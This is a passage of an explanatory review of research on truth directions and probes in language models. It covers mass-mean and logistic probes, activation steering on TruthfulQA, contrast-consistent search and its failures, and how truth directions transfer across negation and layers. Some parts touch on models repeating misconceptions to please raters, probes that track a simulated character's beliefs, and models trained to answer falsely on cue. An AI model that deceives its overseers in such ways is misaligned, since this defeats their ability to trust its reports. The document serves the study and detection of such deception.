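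Adding the opposite of each statement to the training data usually improved transfer. Probes may fail on negated sentences because they detect how closely two things are associated, as Paris and France are. If the training data contain both plain and negated sentences, association no longer predicts the label, so the probe has to use another property. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements improved performance even on datasets unrelated to numbers.

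### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark call their version of difference in means a mass-mean probe. With θ for the difference between the two averages and x measured from the midpoint, the version corrected by the covariance matrix Σ gives the probability of truth as

p(x) = sigmoid(θᵀΣ⁻¹x).

θ is the candidate for the direction along which the model represents truth, while the corrected direction, Σ⁻¹θ, best separates the true statements from the false ones in this dataset.

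Logistic regression finds only the sorting direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that if the activations in each group follow a bell curve with the same covariance Σ, and there are unlimited data, logistic regression points along Σ⁻¹θ, where θ is the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. Statements also differ in ways other than truth, and if another feature's direction isn't perpendicular to θ, changes in that feature shift the reading along θ. Logistic regression compensates by tilting away from that feature's direction. This makes it a better classifier, but its weights no longer point along θ.

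The tilt matters for steering. In the earlier example with two correlated entries, the difference in means was (2, 0) and the best classifying weights were about (2.67, −1.33). Suppose the model uses only the first entry to compute whether a statement is true. Adding (2, 0) moves the average false statement from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which is the average true statement. A push along the classifying direction that changes the probe's score by the same amount is (1.6, −0.8), which ends at (2.6, 0.2). This push covers only 80% of the distance in the entry that the model uses, and it also changes the other entry. With thousands of correlated entries, the shortfall can be much greater.

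A theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues, which Marks and Tegmark cite, gives another reason to favor θ. If two groups have the same average activation, no linear probe can do better than one that gives every activation the same score. So removing a single direction erases all the information about truth that a linear probe could use only if that direction is the difference in means.

### Changing the model's verdict

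To compare the probes' directions as causes, Marks and Tegmark gave the models two translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third to label. They added each direction to the activations at the end of the third statement, or subtracted it. They scaled each one so that, by the probe's own reckoning, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is

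(D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

As before, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treats false translations like true ones or, in the reverse test, true ones like false ones. None of the directions were found using translations.

| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to TRUE | 13B, true to FALSE | 70B, false to TRUE | 70B, true to FALSE |
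|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
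| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction had a much larger effect than the logistic regression direction, whatever the training data. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the advantage was smaller, and it disappeared when the aim was to make true statements look false, so the case against logistic regression rests mainly on the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training statements made the probes better at classifying translations but, in the smaller model, cut the effect of the mass-mean direction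 from 0.71 to 0.26.

Later work repeated the basic result outside the LLaMA-2 family. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. In one example, the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B gave FALSE a probability of 1.00 before steering and TRUE a probability of 0.94 afterwards, whether the direction came from that version or from the base model. In Mistral-7B, directions from the base model also worked almost as well as the instruction-following version's own, so the further training appears to leave the truth direction largely in place.

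### Truth or probable text?

Language models learn by predicting text, so a truth probe might detect whether a statement is likely to be written rather than whether it is true. It probably doesn't detect raw sentence probability, which falls with every added word and is lower for rare words. Azaria and Mitchell compared this probability with their classifier's scores on a few examples. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier scored the first statement 0.03 and the second 0.62. Unusual wording could still affect the score. "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" scored 0.99, while "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which they also counted as true, scored only 0.05.

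Marks and Tegmark tested the idea more systematically with a dataset called "likely". LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The passages include the start of a market report on sweaters and part of a programmer's question about Python. They make no claims that could be true or false, so a probe fitted to them can learn to detect probable endings but not true statements.

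The probes fitted to "likely" classified the Spanish translations well, as expected, because truth and probability nearly coincide there. In negated translations, the most likely ending usually makes the statement false, and truth has a correlation of −0.89 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the statement. On datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated like this, they did worse than chance.

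In the published results that Garg re-analysed, probes fitted to plain and negated statements about cities scored 96% to 99% on negated translations, while a text classifier trained on the same statements scored 50%. This is strong evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the probes detect probable text, because such a probe would have misclassified most of the negated translations. The probes could still be detecting a property that accompanies truth even in negated sentences, such as being widely believed or easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate these properties from truth using their uncontroversial statements.

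The steering results are less decisive, because the test used only plain translations. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction from "likely" made false translations look true about as effectively as most truth directions. It was much worse at making true translations look false, with an effect of 0.27, compared with 0.89 or more for every direction fitted to true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why a direction that classifies truth so poorly steers so well.

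### Steering a model towards truthful answers

In 2023, Kenneth Li, the lead researcher on the Othello model, and four colleagues proposed inference-time intervention to make a model's own answers more truthful, which goes well beyond flipping a label. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and ran each question through the model with true and false answers attached. At the last token, they recorded the output of every attention head and fitted a linear probe to each. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so it needs 1,024 probes. They chose to change the heads whose probes best predicted truth on held-out questions.

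While the model writes its answer, the method shifts each chosen head at every token:

new output = old output + α·σ·θ.

Here θ is a direction of length 1 pointing from the head's average output for false answers to its average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. Scaling by σ keeps the shift proportional to how much each head's output normally varies. A few hundred labelled examples were enough to find the directions. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the truthfulness score on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. However, Marks and Tegmark point out that the directions came from the same kind of data used in the test.

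A model can also be truthful by declining to answer, so most studies compute a combined score by multiplying the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones. Li and colleagues found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness as α increased. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports the same pattern for a related method in LLaMA2-7B-chat, where strong steering produced truthful but uninformative answers. The newer method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) largely avoids this trade-off. It raised the combined score of Llama-3-8B by about 17% while more than 96% of the answers remained informative.

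Inference-time intervention is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *RealControlBench* (2026), but most later studies have found smaller effects than the doubling in Alpaca. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Llama 2 7B Chat and measured how likely the model was to produce truthful and false replies to 50 open-ended prompts. Even for the quarter of replies where the model's original preference was weakest, the normalised log-likelihood rose by only 0.08 for truthful replies and fell by 0.08 for false ones. The method did help, but there was little to improve because the model already favored nearly all the truthful replies.

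Other steering methods show similarly modest gains on newer models. *LinEAS* (2025) tested two such methods on models from the Qwen and Gemma families, using multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions with only one correct answer. With 1,024 examples to learn from, the methods improved accuracy by at most about 5%. With 32 examples, one of them made some models less accurate than they were without steering. These figures are not directly comparable with Alpaca's, since choosing from a list is a different task from writing an answer.

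Steering may also do no better than prompting. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers many concepts besides truth, found that steering did not outperform prompting or further training. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors on TruthfulQA answers for Google's Gemini 1.5 models. On the first version of the models, the vectors raised scores by more than 10%. On an updated version, steering raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but putting 256 example questions in the prompt raised it to 95%. They also came to doubt whether TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, since a vector might only teach a model to spot patterns in the wording of the correct answers.

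*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests a further limit. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along truth directions fitted to particular subjects mostly increased its preference for correct answers. The increase was large where the model had already strongly preferred the correct answer, but minimal where it had preferred the incorrect one.

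## Can truth be found without labels?

Marks and Tegmark could label their statements because anyone can look up which country Chicago is in. Reliable labels are much harder to get for questions people often get wrong, such as whether a long program contains a hidden flaw. If people label such examples anyway, a probe may learn to predict their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues illustrated this problem with the human simulator.

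Training a model to write true text has the same weakness. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to please human raters may make errors the raters can't detect. They proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies instead on the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. CCS looks for a direction in the activations that obeys this rule.

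### Contrast-consistent search

The method starts with yes-or-no questions that have no answer labels. For "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher runs the model on both and records the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that merely detected the word "Yes" would give perfectly opposite results for every pair. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues average all the "Yes" activations and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same separately for the "No" activations:

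x⁺ = "Yes" activation − average "Yes" activation

x⁻ = "No" activation − average "No" activation

Suppose that, along some direction, "Yes" contributes 5 and "No" contributes −5, while a true text adds 1 and a false text subtracts 1. If "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, the "Yes" and "No" activations average 5 and −5, and subtracting these averages leaves 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. But if the right answer is always "no", every "Yes" activation is 4 and every "No" activation is −4, so subtracting the averages leaves zero everywhere and removes the difference between true and false texts along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". All the original experiments used datasets in which each answer was right equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that an imbalance can make the method fail, and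 questions whether the method is free of labels if someone has to balance them first.

The next step is to fit a linear probe, p(x) = sigmoid(w·x + b), by minimizing a loss. For each pair, the loss is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, since one of the two probabilities should be close to 0.

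| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the confidence term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by setting w and b to zero, which gives every text a probability of 0.5. Without the consistency term, it could do so by giving every text a probability of 0. Burns and colleagues train a probe from each of ten random starting points, minimizing the average loss over all pairs, and keep the one with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). If p(x⁺) is 0.8 and p(x⁻) is 0.3, the average is 0.75, so the answer is "Yes".

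The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gives 0 to every true text and 1 to every false one also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which uses the test labels to make one binary choice. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle settle this choice without labels, because such a statement is true only if both parts are.

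Some related methods depend more on labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) pairs a correct completion of a sentence with an incorrect one, so whoever writes the pairs has to know the facts. The algorithm that finds the direction doesn't use that knowledge, and would find the same direction if someone scrambled which completion in each pair was marked true. Pairs made by adding "Yes" and "No" to a question can be written without knowing the facts.

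### Accuracy and misleading prompts

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks involving review sentiment, article topics, story endings and questions about a passage, among others. They compared CCS with the models' own answers, after adjusting the threshold so that each model chose both answers equally often. They also tried a simpler method that needs no labels, which subtracts x⁻ from x⁺ and takes the first principal component of the differences, much as in Zou and colleagues' representation reading. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and about nine prompts for each. The mean leaves out T0 because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets.

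| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| First principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

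CCS was on average 4 points more accurate than the models' own answers, and its accuracy varied about half as much from prompt to prompt. It was still 12.5 points less accurate than logistic regression with labels, so it missed much of the information available to a linear probe. The direction it found also worked across tasks, since probes fitted only to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, about the same as probes fitted to each dataset separately.

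The more important test was whether CCS still works when a model's answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with incorrectly answered questions, expecting the models to keep answering incorrectly. Most models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. UnifiedQA's results were much the same when the added questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than any imitation of errors. The result also depends on which part of the model is probed. The accuracy of CCS was stable in the encoder, which processes the question. In the decoder, which produces the answer, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's answers.

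### How much does the loss contribute?

In the table, the first principal component does nearly as well as CCS, although it uses no probabilities and no explicit rule about negation. In *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, Emmons (2023) concluded that the contrast pairs account for almost all of CCS's success and that the loss adds little. Emmons used slightly different figures from those in the table and calculated that the simpler method reached 97% of CCS's accuracy.

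There is a mathematical reason for this, which Emmons credits to Nora Belrose. Let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Principal component analysis picks the direction along which X − Y varies most. Normalization has set both averages to zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms grow as the scores move away from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term raises the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A pair with scores of 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, a pair with scores of 1 and 1 contributes nothing, and a pair with scores of 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only 0.04. The simpler method therefore favors confident and opposite scores too, without a special loss.

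In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two terms of the loss separately in Llama-2-7b. On five datasets where the full loss gave accuracies of 87% to 100%, the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%, and the consistency term alone gave only 60% to 70%. Accuracy remained low when they prevented the consistency-only probe from giving every text a probability of 0.5.

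Their explanation is that the activations barely vary along many directions. Along such a direction, both probabilities are close to 0.5 and add up to about 1 regardless of the texts' content. The confidence term pushes the search towards directions with large variation. Burns and colleagues had interpreted this term as a second rule of logic, that every statement is either true or false, but in practice it seems to work mainly by favoring prominent features, which is a problem if the most prominent feature isn't truth.

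### Arbitrary features and other people's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish knowledge from other features. Take any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question contains the letter z. Let h be 1 for questions that contain it and 0 for the rest, and define a probe by

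p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

The probe's outputs are 1 and 0 for a question with a z, and 0 and 1 for a question without one. In both cases they add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value, even though the probe answers "Yes" to exactly those questions that contain a z.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Wherever a probe's answer differs from the answer that some arbitrary rule would give, replace both outputs p with 1 − p. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No" and leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term would fall from 0.09 to 0.04, because it only rewards outputs close to 0. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a flaw and use a symmetric version that also rewards outputs close to 1:

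min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻))².

This is 0.04 before and after the change. So for every probe, another probe that follows the arbitrary rule has the same loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a weighted sum of real activations can produce them or that training would find them. For example, a model is unlikely to have a direction in its activations that marks questions containing a z. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features the method finds in practice, mainly using the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

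They first added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS had classified the reviews well without these words, but its accuracy dropped to 50% with them. Many of its probes, which differed only in their random starting points, now separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Principal component analysis and clustering also separated the prompts by the added word. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews, but it was no longer the most prominent feature.

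Opinions, unlike such odd additions, appear in real datasets. In the second experiment, each prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. All the methods without labels then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, resisted a single statement of the opinion but showed a similar pattern when Alice repeated it.

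In the third experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, named the wrong topic whenever a text was about a company, but it never stated her opinion about the new text to be classified. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give for new texts about companies, but did well on other topics. Principal components and clustering mostly gave the right answer.

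These results don't prove that the probes read a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the second experiment, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word at the end of the prompt matches the word in Alice's opinion. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the results in other models in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Stated opinions often distracted the probes, but less strongly, and the result about companies did not reproduce in any of three models.

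### Normalizing within clusters

"Banana" can mislead a probe even though it occurs in both texts of a pair, and so should change both activations equally and cancel out of the difference. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this happens because models also represent combinations of features along separate directions. For example, a direction could have the value 1 when a text combines "positive" with "banana" or "negative" with "shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The two texts in a pair would then have opposite values along this direction, as they do for truth.

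Subtracting the averages doesn't remove this feature, because half of the texts labelled "positive" have a value of 1 and half have −1, so their average is zero. But every "positive" text that ends in "banana" has a value of 1, so subtracting that group's own average would leave zero for those texts.

Cluster normalization uses this fact without requiring the researcher to know about the added words. It averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel whatever differs between them, including truth. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages. Within each cluster, the researcher normalizes the activations for the two answers separately, as in the original method, and then fits one probe to the pairs from all clusters. The difference between true and false texts should remain after normalization, because each cluster contains both kinds of text for each answer.

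Laurito and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with Mistral-7B:

| Added to the prompts | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | First principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 68% | 69% |

Logistic regression with labels reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so cluster normalization recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues had also found that the wording of the instructions affects the result. On a set of tricky claims, CCS was 76% accurate when the prompt presented answers as those of a careful Professor Smith and 66% accurate with a plain prompt. Cluster normalization left both figures almost unchanged. Laurito and colleagues say that their method removes distracting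 features but does not distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

Schouten and Bloem instead look for several directions at once. They rank directions by how much the difference between a pair's two activations varies, relative to how much the activations themselves vary. This has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. If the first direction scores much higher than the rest, the pairs probably differ in only one important feature.

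The pairs in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, did not pass this check. In one question, a host served dinner, and the two possible results are "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious". The first direction measured whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, while CCS was usually close to chance. Schouten and Bloem could find the two candidates from the ranking, but they had to read examples and check labels to learn which one tracked the correct answer.

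### Newer methods without labels

More recent work applies the idea of consistency to whole sets of answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization, which doesn't use activations. It searches for a set of true/false labels with a high value of

α × Σ log P(label | its example, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

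The first part measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label from all the others. Labels that follow a concept the model has learned score highly, and random labels score poorly. The second part counts violations of simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any resulting contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that doesn't improve the score, but less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the finished labels.

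With Llama 3 models, the method reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 63.0% for the best CCS probe and 92.0% for training on the correct labels. For judging solutions to school mathematics problems, the three figures were 77.0%, 67.0% and 78.1%. The method also did better than people at judging which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right 60% of the time, while the method was right about 80% of the time, as often as a model trained on correct labels.

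These results show that a model can produce good labels without help, but not that it represents truth along a direction. The method also requires the model to have a prominent concept that matches the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and the method did no better than chance.

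Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most to the method's success. As with CCS, the logical part of the score matters less. Removing it made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. But on a task about which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, removing it almost always led the search to give every example the same label. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels can be about as accurate as this method's when a model simply labels the examples several times, using its previous labels as a guide each time.

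*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats coherence as a preference for the labels that can be described most briefly using the pretrained model. If the theory is right, the methods should do well when the correct answers form the simplest pattern by this measure, but a popular misconception might form an equally simple one.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) contains the most demanding tests so far. Using Llama 3.1 models, the researchers tried CCS, principal components, repeated self-labelling and several combinations on data less convenient than the usual benchmarks. When the prompt included a professor's favored answer to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Cluster normalization didn't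 help much. The professor named a different number in each problem, so there may have been no clear clusters to find.

The methods failed in a more worrying way on politicians' statements. The prompts asked whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly all the methods' classifications matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions were combinations of many principal components. One of the methods that failed was a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's labeled "larger than" statements, so labels from an easy task didn't solve the problem either.

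Canavan and colleagues also tested sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, none of the methods that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe fitted to "larger than" statements reached 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter one. In a third test, the methods' confidence was about as high on political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer, as on mathematics. In real use, nobody would have the labels needed to notice such failures.

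### Whose beliefs are consistent?

Adding more logical rules would exclude some mistaken probes, but not one that tracks the opinions of a coherent character. A rule for "and" would exclude a probe that detects "Banana", because whether a combined statement ends in "Banana" does not depend on how its parts ended. But suppose Alice believes that Chicago is in Canada and accepts everything that follows, such as that Chicago is not in the United States and that its mayor works in Canada. Her answers follow the same rules of logic as the correct ones but start from a different belief, and logic alone cannot determine which starting point is the model's own.

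Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent many such viewpoints, because this helps them predict text written by people from different cultures and political groups. Burns has suggested that a model may have so few truth-like features that researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. Nobody has established how many there are, and even with a short list, researchers would need a test other than consistency to choose among them.

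Consistency might even exclude the right entry. A model's own beliefs could contradict each other, as people's often do, while its representation of an ideal expert's answers would not. (Whether a state has to be coherent to count as a belief at all is a separate question.)

Logical consistency can therefore narrow the candidates but cannot identify the model's own belief. Methods that have succeeded without labels have also relied on the correct answer being the most prominent difference between the texts or the simplest pattern for the model to predict. Checking this requires other evidence, such as labels for questions people can answer, or models trained to answer falsely on cue. Steering alone would not be enough, because a model writing Alice's lines would use its representation of Alice's opinion to choose the next word.

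## Does one truth direction work across subjects, sentence forms and tasks?

A probe fitted to easy facts would be useful if it also worked on questions that nobody can label. Researchers test whether a probe generalizes by fitting it to one kind of statement and applying it to another. The smallest change they have tried is adding the word "not".

### Plain statements and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and the same kind of nonlinear probe. They then negated some of the statements about science and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best of ten probes at three of the model's 60 layers.

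| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, after more training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated company statements | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated company statements, after more training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Five of the six probes trained only on plain statements scored below that. Additional training that included the plain version of every test statement and negations from the other subject raised accuracy to 63% at most. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth at all.

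### A direction that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a less pessimistic explanation. They collected statements on six subjects, including cities, Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements, and negated each one. They then approximated every activation as

activation ≈ average of its dataset + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in plain sentences and from true to false in negated ones. The product τ·p is 1 whenever the sentence would be true without its "not", so it has the same value for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

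Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). A difference-in-means probe fitted only to plain sentences then points along (1, 2), a mixture of the two. Its scores, measured from each dataset's average, are as follows.

| Statement | Truth | Position | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Vietnam | false | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Vietnam | true | (1, −2) | −3 |
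| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe classifies every plain sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly. In general, a true negated sentence scores |t_G|² − |t_P|². The probe therefore labels true negated sentences false and false ones true when t_P is longer than t_G, cannot separate them when the lengths are equal, and classifies them correctly when t_G is longer. If the training data contain equal numbers of plain and negated sentences, the average true statement is at (1, 0) and the average false one at (−1, 0). The second coordinate cancels, leaving only t_G, which would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes improved when they added the opposite of each statement.

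Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions, t_G and t_P, by least squares in layer 12 of the instruction-following version of LLaMA3-8B. When they held out one subject at a time, t_G classified that subject's plain and negated statements well, while t_P got nearly all the negated ones wrong. True and false numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated along t_G alone. Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in three other models, including one from the Gemma family.

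A classifier also needs a threshold, and Bürger and colleagues found that no single threshold suits every kind of sentence. Plain and negated sentences need slightly different thresholds, and the readings along t_G shrink as sentences get longer. Their full method therefore multiplies the reading by the square root of the number of tokens and adds a second reading of whether the sentence is negated. The table compares this method with logistic regression and CCS, all fitted to plain and negated statements.

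| Test data | Bürger and colleagues' method | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out subjects | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Clear lies and truthful replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

On new subjects, the method has no advantage over logistic regression. It does better on new kinds of text, although the role-play test used only 104 replies from one model. Conference slides for *Truth is Universal* also give a slightly lower figure of 93.8%. The 75% accuracy on statements joined by "and" or "or" is well below the accuracy on simple statements, even though joining two statements doesn't require any new facts.

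If the truth of a negated sentence is readable but lies along a different direction, a probe trained on negated sentences should do well on them. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this for Llama 3.1 8B. When nonlinear probes were trained and tested on negated sentences, their AUROC was no lower than for plain ones. So Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had learned a rule that applied to plain sentences, and their result does not mean that activations lack information about the truth of negated ones.

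How far plain and negated sentences share a direction also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted four kinds of probe to plain statements and tested them on the negations. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level. Transfer failed on all six subjects in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. The four kinds of probe performed almost identically in the more capable models, so the differences between models are unlikely to come from the choice of probe.

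### From early layers to late ones

Bürger and colleagues examined one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the relation between the two directions changes with depth. Their probes for plain sentences rank false negated sentences above true ones between layers 4 and 10, but classify both plain and negated sentences well in the middle layers.

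The share of truth-related variation along each direction explains this pattern. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 0.38 of that variation and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12 both account for about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G accounts for more than t_P, whose share is falling. These shares grow with the squared lengths of the two directions, so the formula above predicts inverted scores at layer 7, little separation around layer 12 and correct scores in later layers.

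Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture at layer 12 reflects a transition in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how models represent truth. The early layers have plausibly matched Paris with France but not yet applied the negation, since t_P tracks whether the sentence would be true without "not". The timing may explain some of the failures Bao and colleagues found, because they also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12. It can't explain every probe failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last layers of an older model.

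Researchers often choose the layer where the activations for true and false statements differ most relative to the variation within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. A layer chosen using one task can therefore be too early for another.

### Sums and lists

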